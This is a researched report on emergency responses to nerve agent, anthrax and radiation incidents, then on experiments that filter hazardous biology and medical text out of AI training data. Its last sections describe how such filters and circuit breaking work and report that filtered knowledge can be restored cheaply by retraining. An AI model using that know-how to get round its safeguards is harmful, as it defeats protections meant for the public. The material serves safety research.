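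Many people wanted to know why the washing advice had taken a week. To reassure people, officials had added that it applied to fewer than 500 of them, but some took the figure to mean that a great many were in danger. Residents also worried about walking around the city while decontamination workers wore full protective suits. Chris Whitty, then chief scientific adviser at the health department, later said that the advice "didn't land brilliantly well". The experience made officials more reluctant to issue further warnings.

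### What responders learned after March

The radio station This is The Coast reports that Hughes saw no need to have trained anyone beyond specialist medics before the first attack, when somebody used a nerve agent in an English city without warning. He considered wider training appropriate after that attack. It took place, but he thought it should have reached more people.

The first finding is easier to accept than it may seem, because ambulance crews and police officers have to prepare for many emergencies and nobody had expected this one. After March, the case for warning them was much stronger, and the warning could have been short. It could have told patrol officers that an apparent overdose with heavy sweating and drooling might be something else, without requiring them to understand acetylcholinesterase.

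Ambulance staff in Salisbury picked up much of this knowledge without a formal course. They worked alongside people who had treated the Skripals, and the attack had been in the news for months. An ambulance crew elsewhere in the country would have had fewer colleagues to learn it from.

### The morning of 30 June in Amesbury

At 10:14 on Saturday 30 June, Charlie Rowley called an ambulance for Dawn Sturgess. He had found her in the bath with her clothes on, convulsing and foaming at the mouth. Eight minutes later he told the call handler she was not breathing. The first paramedic arrived about a minute later and found her heart had stopped. Ambulance staff gave her oxygen, at least seven doses of adrenaline and, as a precaution, naloxone. Her heart started again after half an hour or more, and an ambulance took her to hospital shortly before midday.

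Lawyers for Dawn Sturgess's family and for Rowley had feared that responders might have been slow to treat the pair for nerve agent poisoning. Hughes therefore asked a consultant paramedic, two intensive care specialists, a pathologist and an expert on brain scans whether better treatment could have saved her. They agreed that she could not have been saved by the time the first paramedic reached her, or even earlier. The poison had stopped her breathing first, so her brain was already short of oxygen when her heart stopped. The evidence they reviewed included scans taken within an hour of her arrival at hospital. Her family had accepted this conclusion by the time of the hearings.

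This is the firmest evidence from the four incidents on whether earlier knowledge would have saved a particular patient. Better advice about symptoms, however widely circulated, could not have changed the outcome of her treatment. The evidence about Litvinenko was less conclusive.

An earlier diagnosis might have helped Rowley. According to Hughes, Rowley came into contact with the Novichok at the same time as Sturgess. After the ambulance left, he went to a pharmacy and then to a church fête, and returned to the flat at about 15:30. If somebody had suspected a nerve agent that morning, responders could have decontaminated him, kept him under observation and sealed the flat. The diagnosis would have been hard to make, because a patient whose heart has stopped shows few of the signs that might distinguish one poison from another.

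### Paramedics and police at Rowley's flat

A friend called an ambulance for Rowley at 18:42. The two paramedics who arrived five minutes later found him leaning against a wall, sweating and salivating heavily and making "mooing" noises. They first thought he must have overdosed. But his salivation and stiff muscles did not fit an overdose, and they knew another ambulance had been to the same address that morning. Both worked in Salisbury and knew what had happened to the Skripals, although neither had treated them.

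The first two paramedics put on protective clothing before they touched Rowley, and asked their control room for the police, the fire brigade and a specialist hazardous materials team. A third paramedic, Ian Parsons, who had been at the bench in March, soon joined them and suspected the same kind of poisoning. They gave Rowley naloxone in case he had taken opioids and atropine in case Parsons was right, after which he salivated less. An expert witness called the treatment exemplary and said it might have been a key contribution to saving his life.

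The police had reached a different conclusion before they arrived, that Rowley had taken an overdose. Their records linked him to drug dealing, and some officers knew him and the friend who was with him. Two officers went into the flat wearing gloves but no other substantial protection, and crossed a cordon although Parsons had warned them not to. They found needles, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. One of the officers then drove the ambulance that took Rowley to hospital.

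The police had good grounds for suspecting drugs, as Hughes acknowledges. Rowley injected heroin, and he had probably taken drugs the evening before. Their mistake was to treat a likely explanation as established when the paramedics, who knew more about the alternative, disagreed. Everyone in the room knew something about the March attack, but the paramedics knew what a poisoned patient had looked like and the police knew more about Rowley, so each service needed the other's information to judge the case.

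National guidelines already told the emergency services to meet at the scene, share what they knew and make decisions together. That did not happen, because the police view overrode the others. The inquiry considered that the consequences could have been catastrophic if the officers searching the flat had touched the bottle containing the Novichok.

### How the doubts disappeared between the flat and the hospital

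Another detective, Kerry Lawes, had gone to the hospital to ask about Sturgess. Stephen Jukes, the consultant in charge of her care, had also helped treat the Skripals. He thought opioids were the most likely cause, but he had a slight worry that the Skripals' poisoning was being repeated or that somebody had sold drugs contaminated with an organophosphate. Lawes noted him saying that he would have thought it was an overdose if not for the events in March.

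She told an officer at the flat only that the hospital was treating Sturgess as a probable overdose. She told the police control room that the hospital was satisfied with that explanation but that tests were still to come. The officers at the flat did not tell her that the paramedics suspected a nerve agent, so Jukes heard from her about Rowley's involvement with drugs but not about the paramedics' suspicions. Knowing of them might have turned his slight worry into a serious one.

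The hospital's own expert, Russell, was also misled. He had contacted Porton Down in March, and he gave his opinion again that Saturday evening. A colleague told him that the police and the hospital knew both patients for misusing drugs and alcohol. Russell knew that the paramedics suspected an organophosphate, but he accepted the history of drug use as the likely explanation and did not ask them why they disagreed. He also did not ask what drugs they had given Rowley, so he did not know about the atropine, which may have reduced the signs that would have changed his mind. By late evening he considered a chemical weapon highly unlikely and saw no need for decontamination at the hospital.

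The information about Sturgess was also false. She drank heavily, but everyone who knew her said that she avoided illegal drugs. Police officers described the pair as well-known addicts, and the officers and their force later apologised for including her in that description.

Because of his doubts, Jukes messaged an expert at Porton Down that evening to ask whether rapid test kits for the enzyme were still available, and the next day he had blood samples sent to a laboratory in Birmingham. On Monday 2 July the police, who still suspected contaminated drugs, warned local drug users. That theory fit Rowley's habits and symptoms and was reasonable while everyone waited for results, but it meant the warning went to the wrong people.

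Experience from March had mixed effects in June. It led the paramedics to protect themselves and give Rowley atropine soon after meeting him, whereas in March the only early dose had been given by accident. At the hospital, it led one consultant to order tests, but Russell, the doctor with the most relevant training, still accepted the wrong explanation. He knew about nerve agents but lacked two facts about this patient that the ambulance crew could have given him.

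### The warning that nobody issued in March

On 11 July investigators found a small bottle of Novichok in Rowley's flat, with packaging that made it look like an ordinary gift. He had apparently picked it up somewhere and later given it to Sturgess. On 4 July Davies had advised the public not to pick up anything they had not dropped themselves. Lawyers for Sturgess's family argued that this advice was easy to give and understand, and that officials should have given it in March. Giving it then might have stopped Rowley from taking the bottle or Sturgess from accepting it.

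Davies believed she had given it in March. The home secretary told Parliament the same on 5 July, and Public Health England, the agency chiefly responsible for advising the public, told the World Health Organization. Hughes found they were mistaken. Such an announcement would have led to press coverage and written guidance, and there was neither. Davies had worried about discarded poison at the time, and even had nightmares about it, which may have influenced her memory. She accepted in evidence that she might be wrong.

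Officials had considered the idea. Notes of a meeting on 9 March record that they were moving towards a message about not picking up unidentified containers. A week later the health department drew up a worst-case document with three scenarios, one of which was somebody finding discarded poison by accident. The document did not estimate how likely this was, and its author recommended showing it to few people. A senior Public Health England official told the inquiry that she had never seen it.

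The best evidence of why no warning followed comes from an interview in June 2018, during a government review of the response. A health department official said that people had thought of a discarded bottle and had agreed to be ready to treat more patients, but "not to stoke panic" by announcing a hypothetical danger. They had assumed that the attacker was acting "professionally". The interviewer's notes were taken before Sturgess fell ill, so neither the official nor the interviewer could have been trying to explain her death. No minutes record the decision. Hughes calls that an error and holds Public Health England mainly responsible for it.

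He concluded that the decision was nevertheless reasonable. Telling people not to pick things up would also have told them that a nerve agent might be anywhere, and frightened people might have overwhelmed the hospital and the police with false alarms. This is The Coast reports that 87 people went to A&E, which suggests that the concern was realistic, even if the number was manageable. It also seemed unlikely that trained agents would leave such a dangerous substance where anyone could find it. If they had, it could have been anywhere on their route, including London and its airports, so a warning would have had to alarm a vast number of people.

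The argument about likelihood is the weakest of these. It rested on an assumption about how professional killers behave, and the document that raised the scenario had left its probability open. Even a low probability might have justified a warning, because one forgotten container could do so much harm. The fear of causing alarm was better founded, because officials had just seen how people reacted to much milder advice about washing clothes. Hughes accepts that other professionals might have decided differently, and claims only that the choice was within the range of reasonable decisions without hindsight.

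It is, in his words, "simply impossible to say" whether a warning would have saved Sturgess. Rowley had probably found the bottle before officials could have issued one, and he habitually picked up discarded things. Both were hungover on the morning he gave her the bottle, and she might or might not have remembered the advice.

The police had also kept information from health officials, as the FBI had in 2001. By the time Sturgess fell ill, the police had reconstructed parts of the suspects' routes through Salisbury and knew that a London hotel room was contaminated, but they told Public Health England only afterwards. Hughes thought the secrecy was justified, since a hostile state might have tried to learn how much the police knew. Parts of the suspects' journey were not caught on camera, so health officials would not have known where to look even if the police had shared everything. At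 most, they would have had another reason to issue the general warning.

### The family's response

The inquiry published its report on 4 December 2025. In a statement issued by their solicitors (Birnberg Peirce, *Statement on behalf of Dawn Sturgess' family*, 2025), Sturgess's relatives said that the police had wrongly described her as a drug user and had led the public to believe that she had somehow contributed to her own death. They also objected that the police's incorrect assessment had "trumped" the paramedics'. Hughes largely agrees with them on both points.

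The chair's terms of reference allowed him to make recommendations, but he made none. The family called this a "matter for real concern" and said that there must be "reflection and change", according to the Coventry Telegraph's *Nerve agent death report 'falls short'* (2025). The chair had heard that the authorities had already acted on some of the failures. Wiltshire Police had recirculated the guidelines on working with other emergency services. He was also satisfied, after hearing secret evidence that the public cannot check, that there is now an adequate system for alerting local police when somebody like Skripal is involved in an incident.

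## How long the gaps lasted, and whether closing them sooner would have changed outcomes

Responders who lack knowledge of an agent can lose time before anyone thinks to consult a reference source, and again while waiting for a useful answer. The table gives both delays for the main gaps in the four incidents. Times are measured from when the first patient fell ill or sought help to when responders had an answer they could act on. Most are approximate because people seldom recorded when they first asked.

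| Incident | What responders lacked | Who had it | What prompted the first question | First patient to question | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | Name of the poison, advice on antidotes (identification, management) | Police, military, doctors in Matsumoto | Nothing at St. Luke's, where the call from Matsumoto came unasked | No recorded question; the call came after about 2½ hours | Immediate at St. Luke's; other hospitals found the poison centre's lines busy for hours |
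| Tokyo, 1995 | Danger from patients' clothing (exposure) | Doctors in Matsumoto | Illness among ambulance crews | No recorded question | Crews and hospital staff worked it out themselves |
| Anthrax, Florida, 2001 | That the illness was anthrax (recognition, identification) | Hospital and public health laboratories | Preliminary test results | About 6 hours in Florida, but 6 days after the first skin case further north | About 2 days |
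| Anthrax, mail centres, 2001 | That sealed letters could endanger postal workers (exposure) | Nobody at the responsible agencies | Suspicion in Florida that a letter had carried spores | At most 16 days | 9 days, with a wrong answer in between |
| Litvinenko, 2006 | That the poison was radioactive, and how to test for it (recognition, identification) | Physicists and specialist laboratories | Hair loss and bone marrow failure | 13 days | 8 days |
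| Salisbury, 2018 | That the poison was a nerve agent (recognition, management) | Porton Down; one police officer suspected it | Signs that did not fit an overdose, and who the patient was | Hours for the police, until the next day for the hospital | Enzyme results about 36 hours after the collapse |
| Amesbury, 2018 | That the March poison had returned (recognition) | Paramedics suspected it; Porton Down could test for it | A consultant's memory of March | Until the same evening | At most 4 days |

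### Whether most of the delay came before the question

Litvinenko's illness is the clearest example of responders being slow to ask and experts then answering quickly. Of the 21 days between his first vomiting and the polonium result, 13 passed before anyone checked for radiation. Six more passed before his samples reached the Atomic Weapons Establishment, whose staff then needed less than two days to identify the polonium.

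The six days in the middle are different, because Litvinenko's haematologist had already considered radiation and a Geiger counter had given a misleading reading. *Diagnosis and treatment of polonium poisoning* mentions another test, a count of damaged chromosomes, which may show that radiation has injured a patient even if none reaches a detector outside the body. It is unclear whether Litvinenko still had enough white blood cells for this test.

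In Florida, doctors thought of anthrax within hours, and most of the delay was the two days they then waited for confirmation. In Tokyo, doctors at St. Luke's did not need to ask anyone before giving atropine, and the hospitals that did ask for help had to wait for a free telephone line.

Salisbury is harder to classify. *Next Generation Nerve Agents* (2019), from ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service for emergency planners, is an interview with two American officials who had studied the case and met some of the clinicians. They said that an intensive care doctor considered cholinergic poisoning on the first night but rejected it because the patients had no fluid in their lungs. Nurses changed sheets that were wet with sweat, although neither patient had a fever. If this is right, the doctor had the correct idea within hours and the nurses had a clue that supported it.

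The account of the doctor's reasoning is plausible but needs some caution, because the interview is second-hand and differs from the sworn evidence in places. The officials said that neither patient had trouble breathing, but Hughes found that neither could breathe unaided when they reached hospital. The officials also said that a police officer who knew about Sergei Skripal's past told the hospital, while the inquiry heard that the police and a consultant had each looked him up online.

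The anthrax letters are the clearest exception. Officials had considered the risk to postal workers by 12 October. The national experts answered promptly but were wrong, and asking them sooner would have produced the same answer.

Overall, the longest delays came before anyone put the right question to a source that could answer it. In several of the incidents, responders had the right suspicion early but dropped it or failed to persuade a colleague. A reference source, such as a poison centre or an AI model, can shorten that part of the delay only if it also prompts the question or makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

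### Which patients, staff and bystanders might have fared better

Only two of the fatal cases had expert witnesses formally assess whether the patient could have survived. They were confident that neither the ambulance crew nor the hospital could have saved Dawn Sturgess, and nearly as confident about Litvinenko. For everyone else, we have to infer the answer from dates and from how similar patients fared.

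Earlier knowledge would most plausibly have saved lives at the Brentwood mail centre. If health officials had offered its workers antibiotics on 15 October, when they offered them to Senate staff, both men who died could have started treatment at least three days before either is known to have sought help. That would probably have given at least one of them a better chance of surviving. But officials would have had to act before they knew of the danger, as officials in Florida did.

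Identifying the poison sooner would probably have made little difference to most patients in Tokyo, because many hospitals were already treating patients for the right class of poison.

Salisbury's doctors did have pralidoxime, but according to ASPR TRACIE they began giving it once they had the diagnosis, 24 to 40 hours into the patients' care. They believed it steadied the Skripals' circulation and improved their urine output. One of the American officials cautioned that the patients were also receiving intensive care and that animal studies of the drug's effect on circulation are inconsistent. Both Skripals survived, so an earlier diagnosis could at most have spared them some injury or time in hospital, but there is no good evidence that it would have. Charlie Rowley, who survived with lasting ill-effects, might have benefited more from an earlier diagnosis.

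Staff would have benefited most in Tokyo, where simple advice about windows and clothing would probably have spared many ambulance technicians. An earlier diagnosis would have protected Salisbury's hospital staff much less. According to the American officials, none of the clinicians treating the Skripals became ill, because they took routine precautions. The three police officers affected at Skripal's house needed more specific advice than a diagnosis.

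The effect on bystanders is the hardest to assess. If Barnet had identified polonium on 15 November, the authorities could have closed the contaminated hotel bar eight days sooner, but nobody knows how many people that would have protected. In Amesbury, knowing where the discarded bottle was would have helped, but no responder or expert knew.

### Goiânia: two weeks without a diagnosis

The four incidents took place in or near cities with large hospitals, and three involved national laboratories early on. An accident in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil, shows what happens when such help is far away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed it in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), relying mainly on experts whom the Brazilian government had designated. Where witnesses disagreed on minor points, the agency chose the most plausible sequence.

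On 13 September 1987 two men removed part of an abandoned radiotherapy machine, hoping to sell it for scrap. Both vomited that day. On 15 September one of them saw a doctor about diarrhoea, dizziness and a swollen hand, and the doctor said he was probably having an allergic reaction to bad food. On 18 September the parts went to a junkyard, whose manager showed the radioactive material inside to relatives and neighbours and gave some of it away. His wife fell ill, and between 21 and 23 September a hospital gave her the same diagnosis. Other doctors later suspected a tropical disease.

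The manager's wife connected the illnesses with the scrap. On 28 September she and an employee took the remains by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that they were "killing her family". That same day a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital began to suspect that radiation had caused his patients' skin injuries. The two doctors separately contacted the head of the local Toxicological Information Centre, and a colleague in the state government suggested asking a physicist.

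The physicist borrowed a radiation monitor from an office that prospected for uranium. It went off the scale while he was still some distance from the building, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He arrived at 10:20 on 29 September, just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river. Thirteen days had passed between the first visit to a doctor and the first question to a specialist, which was answered in less than a day.

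In Goiânia, therefore, people were slow to ask an expert but got an answer quickly once they did. It fits this pattern better than any of the four main incidents, although the nearest major centres for radiation protection were 919 and 1,348 kilometres away. The physicist happened to be visiting, but the city probably would have got its answer anyway, because it had other people who could recognise radiation. The clinic that had left the machine behind had moved to new premises in the city, and its own physicist later helped with the response. For two weeks, however, nobody had a reason to call these people.

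Distance from specialists mattered more after the diagnosis. No medical staff at the Goiânia General Hospital were trained to treat contaminated patients, and the IAEA reports that nobody attended to the patients transferred there until two specialists arrived. The first specialists from other cities reached Goiânia within about a day of the physicist's discovery. They brought published knowledge, including an American guideline on contaminated patients. One senior official had read a report on a similar 1983 accident in Mexico, and on that basis recommended surveying the contamination thoroughly before cleaning it up.

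Four people died: the manager's wife, two of his employees and his six-year-old niece. According to the IAEA's chronology, all four first came near the source on or after 18 September, at least three days after a doctor had seen the first patient. If that doctor had suspected radiation and somebody had traced the source in time, probably none of them would have died. Even a correct diagnosis on 23 September might have saved the girl, who handled a fragment during a meal the next day. The IAEA does not make this argument, but its dates strongly support it. A correct diagnosis would have been remarkable, though, because the first patient's symptoms fitted food poisoning and he may not have mentioned the machine.

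The Goiânia accident also suggests that some incidents become better known than others. The IAEA lists similar accidents in Mexico City, Algeria, Morocco and Ciudad Juárez, and says that useful information was lost because the accessible accounts varied so much. Goiânia's doctors might have read about some of these accidents, but probably not all.

### Navalny: a delayed diagnosis and a good recovery

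On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. About two hours later, a hospital in Omsk admitted him in a coma, sweating and producing a lot of saliva, and staff put him on a ventilator. According to *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Maire, 2022), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, the hospital's deputy chief physician said that doctors had considered poisoning early on but that laboratory tests had ruled it out. On 21 August, the chief physician said publicly that the most likely cause was a metabolic disorder.

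That day Philipp Jacoby, a German air ambulance doctor trained to recognise insecticide poisoning, saw Navalny for about 15 minutes. Navalny's temperature and pulse were low, and his pillow was soaked. Jacoby told Maire that he suggested organophosphate poisoning and that the Omsk doctors rejected the idea aggressively. They also told him they had not given atropine. But doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin later found atropine in samples taken when Navalny arrived, and attributed it to his treatment in Omsk. Atropine would explain why his pupils were wide when Jacoby first saw him, since nerve agents usually shrink them.

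Navalny's lawyers later photographed hospital records that included a blood test from a Moscow laboratory. The test showed cholinesterase at about a tenth of the lower limit of normal. The laboratory received the samples on 25 August, three days after he had left for Germany, so the result cannot have guided his care in Omsk.

*Novichok nerve agent poisoning* (Steindl, Boehmerle and colleagues, 2021) reports that Navalny arrived at the Charité about 55 hours after he fell ill. The doctors diagnosed severe poisoning with a cholinesterase inhibitor from his signs and blood tests, and gave him atropine and obidoxime, a drug related to pralidoxime. The signs they were treating returned to normal within an hour. They stopped obidoxime after a day because a specialised test found no sign that it was restoring the enzyme. They learned that the poison was a Novichok only several days after their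 diagnosis, and they write that this "did not affect therapeutic decisions".

Navalny needed help breathing until day 24 but had almost completely recovered by day 55. Steindl and colleagues presume the decisive factors were early ventilation and the fact that he had not been badly short of oxygen beforehand. Michael Eddleston, a toxicologist at the University of Edinburgh, also told Maire that prompt ventilation in Omsk had probably saved him. These opinions are not entirely independent, since Eddleston co-wrote the commentary published with the case report and Jacoby co-wrote the report.

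This patient survived a delay of more than two days in the stated diagnosis, apparently because the first hospital supported his breathing. It is hard to say more because the timing of the atropine is unknown. If the Omsk doctors gave it to treat poisoning, they had recognised more than they admitted. Russia did not reply to Maire's questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the doctors were mistaken or felt unable to say what they thought. Either way, they had considered poisoning at the start, so they would have learned nothing new from a database that only suggested it.

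### How far Porton Down flatters the record in Salisbury

Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry final report published*, a law firm's summary, credits the Skripals' recovery to the emergency responders, Salisbury District Hospital and Porton Down. The hospital is close to Porton Down's laboratory, so patients elsewhere might not have done as well.

Porton Down's closeness seems to have made little difference to the first diagnosis. Paramedics and doctors still suspected an overdose in March, and in June the same hospital again leaned towards drugs as the cause, despite its experience in March. A hospital also does not need a defence laboratory to confirm the class of poison. According to Steindl and colleagues, tests for butyrylcholinesterase, one of the enzymes that nerve agents block, are widely available because doctors use them to check the liver.

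The Charité had no such laboratory nearby and got specialised tests and advice from a military institute in Munich, at the other end of Germany. But Berlin is also a favourable comparison, because a doctor on the ambulance flight had already suspected the right class of poison, and the receiving team shared his suspicion before the plane landed.

Porton Down's closeness probably helped more over the following weeks, when the hospital needed advice about an agent its doctors had never treated. A hospital without a doctor like Russell, who knew whom to call, might have taken hours or days longer to reach the same experts. The Skripals' outcome would then have depended largely on whether intensive care could keep them alive during the delay, as it did for Navalny.

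### What clinicians know today

Training and warnings have increased since 2018, but recent surveys do not suggest that most clinicians would do much better. Gyllencreutz Castellheim, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical, biological and nerve gas attacks*, surveyed doctors, paramedics and medical students in western Sweden in March 2023. The 35 doctors who answered the questions on nerve gas were all anaesthetists, and 21 were senior consultants. They correctly answered 28.6% of the questions on identifying nerve agents, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. They scored 20.6% on protecting themselves and others. A different group of doctors scored 50.7% on identifying biological agents.

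These figures are rough. Only about 16% of the people invited took part in the three surveys, and low scores may partly reflect difficult questions. The paper's results for nerve gas treatment are also inconsistent. It reports that respondents did worse than chance, with 18% correct, but also that doctors scored 27.1% and students 20.4%, which cannot average 18%. It is safer to say only that both groups did poorly.

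Knowledge of radiation is also uneven. In *Assessment of radiation knowledge among medical personnel in nuclear emergency preparedness*, a survey of 723 staff, clinicians and technicians answered questions on basic terms such as "radioactivity" correctly less than 30% of the time. Yet most of the staff knew how far alpha particles penetrate. That fact explains why a Geiger counter could not rule out Litvinenko's poison, but a doctor would still have to remember it when interpreting a negative reading on the ward.

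Many responders get some CBRN training. *The induction process of new professionals in the Swedish ambulance service* found that 16 ambulance services included CBRN threats and explosives in their introductory training, with practice in wearing protective suits and handling antidotes. Documents like these describe the training a service offers and don't show how much of it a paramedic remembers years later.

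Treating similar patients may prepare doctors better. Steindl and colleagues say that diagnosing organophosphate poisoning "should be straightforward", and Eddleston describes its typical appearance as "wet opioid", meaning signs of opioid overdose with heavy sweating and drooling. Doctors in South Asia see many such patients after pesticide poisoning, and Eddleston says that most recover with clinical care, even in poorly resourced rural hospitals. The American officials were less confident about recognizing it, because the Skripals had few of the expected signs at first and resembled patients who had taken new synthetic drugs.

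The surveys probably make recognition look easier than it is, because anyone answering a questionnaire about nerve gas already knows which class of poison to consider. The crew at the bench in Salisbury had good reason to suspect opioids instead.

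## Experiments on what filtering removes from an AI model

Clinicians who know little about nerve agents or radiation may ask an AI model for help, but a filtered model can draw only on what the filter left in its training text. Researchers have begun to measure what filters remove by comparing filtered and unfiltered models on knowledge the filter should have removed and knowledge it should have kept.

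### How a filter decides what to remove

How much a filter removes depends largely on the threshold that developers set for their classifier's scores. A low threshold removes nearly all the unwanted text but also a lot of harmless text. Raising the threshold removes less of both. Recall and precision measure this trade-off. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is unwanted.

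Some filters remove whole documents. Others flag individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Developers can mask the flagged tokens, so that the model still receives them as context but isn't trained to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder, so that the model never receives them.

### Filtering hazardous biology from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions.

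To build their blocklist, the researchers had another AI model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics related to biological threats. They kept 6,178 terms that were more typical of these papers than of general biology. About 8% of the web pages contained two or more of the terms. The strictest filter removed all of these pages, along with 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training. Milder versions used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents. Using the classifier only in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

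The researchers tested hazardous knowledge both with and without showing the model the possible answers. A model that guessed would score 25% on either test.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, answers shown | Hazardous biology, answers hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
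| Blocklist, with classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when shown the options, but the wording of the options may have helped them. In the original version of this test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers had dropped 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them without seeing the question, but the remaining options probably still contained some clues.

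Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge. Two of the filtered models had a higher average score than the unfiltered one. Nearly all of the larger of these two gains came from a single reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

### How much harmless text the filter removed

These scores do not measure how much useful text the filter removed. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones. But its precision was 58%, or 44% once the researchers added ordinary web pages, so roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share was probably higher in the actual training text, because hazardous documents made up about a third of the labelled collection and must be much rarer on the web. The researchers did not measure precision there, which would have meant labelling a huge number of documents.

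Another of their filters removed a document flagged by the blocklist only if the classifier scored it at least 0.5. This filter discarded 0.94% of the web pages, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone, so the classifier rated about eight in nine of the blocklisted pages as more likely harmless than not.

The researchers also printed a few randomly chosen documents that their milder filter had removed even after the classifier had checked them. These include a report on oil prices that mentions Covid, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software. Losing these would not matter to a responder, but the same filter also removed an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics, and it often removed scientific papers on medicine and public health.

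The blocklist could also affect knowledge unrelated to microbes. A published sample of its terms includes "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells, and "immunosuppressive therapies". A guide to treating bone marrow failure after radiation could easily contain both, and the strictest filter would then discard it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably flag a lot of harmless text. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they regard building better classifiers as a solvable engineering problem.

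### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

To test how well filtered models could use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. When the prompt contained the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

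This could help responders a good deal. If a poison centre attached its treatment guide to each question, a filtered model could probably explain the guide even if it had never seen anything similar. But the experiment supports this only indirectly. The researchers told the AI model that wrote the questions to leave out biodefence, so none of the questions should have been about protection. The summary also always contained the answer, whereas a doctor may need a model to combine a guide with a patient's confusing signs.

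Someone must also choose the right document to give the model. In Salisbury, a doctor who suspected an overdose would have given it a guide to opioids. A model that can search for documents might find the right one from a description of the patient, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can use a search tool without a model. Adding the model would be worthwhile for responders if it searched better than they would have themselves.

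Other safeguards can interfere with this solution. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. These models did badly on the questions even when the summary was in the prompt. The researchers see this as a reason to combine circuit breaking with filtering, since a malicious user can supply documents too. The combination might also stop a model from using a hospital's guide to anthrax, but they did not test that.

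### Removing medicine and trying to keep biology

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they instead used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it from models while keeping biology, an overlapping subject. The experiment also shows how a model would answer a responder's questions if a filter had thoroughly removed clinical text from its training data.

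The classifier labeled each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not noticeably change their scores in other subjects.

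In a separate comparison, models with 521 million parameters kept more knowledge of biology, for the same loss of medical knowledge, when the filter removed individual tokens rather than whole documents.

Glarou and Jaggi found a larger effect on biology. They measured how low a probability each model gave to the correct answers to test questions and compared this with the result for an unfiltered model. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. A higher number means a greater loss of knowledge.

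| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering plus active suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With either kind of filtering alone, biology lost about a third as much as medicine. Token filtering removed much more medical knowledge here, so the two methods were not matched and the result does not refute Rathi and Radford's comparison. In active suppression, the researchers periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. This removed the most medical knowledge and damaged biology less than token filtering did, so it seems possible to separate neighbouring fields better. With all three methods, biology still lost several times as much as the other subjects, a loss that an average over many subjects would largely hide.

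### When a filtered model does not know the answer

Gaps in a model's knowledge can be hard for users to notice. Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions and had another AI model grade the answers. After token filtering, correct answers became about ten times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. Some answers were obviously useless, but others were fluent and false. One model described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A responder asking about an antidote would probably be better off with no answer than with a plausible wrong one.

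Developers could train a filtered model to decline questions about the field removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine. Models trained without the medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The approach worked badly with document filtering, because those models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

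The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If a filter removed most text about nerve agents, a model might have similar trouble telling a question about treatment from a question about weapons, and might refuse to answer a paramedic. The experiment did not test this, but developers have good reason to check, because they may want a model to answer the treatment question and refuse the weapons question.

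### What the protein models add

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Developers can filter this data more precisely than text because databases record which organism each protein comes from. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

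Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins was wider for larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

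In models with 650 million parameters, removing some viral families from the training data mostly affected the models' knowledge of those families. A narrow filter can therefore leave knowledge of related material largely intact, but the models could not make up for a missing family with what they had learned about its relatives. If the same holds for written text, a model trained on many texts about poisoning may still lack the details of one unusual poison.

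In this study, anyone with suitable data could restore the lost performance for less than 80 US dollars of computing time, even in the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their filtered language models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as other safeguards withstood. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the language filter would also take less than 100 dollars of computing time if the right text were already available. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting such text may be the real obstacle.

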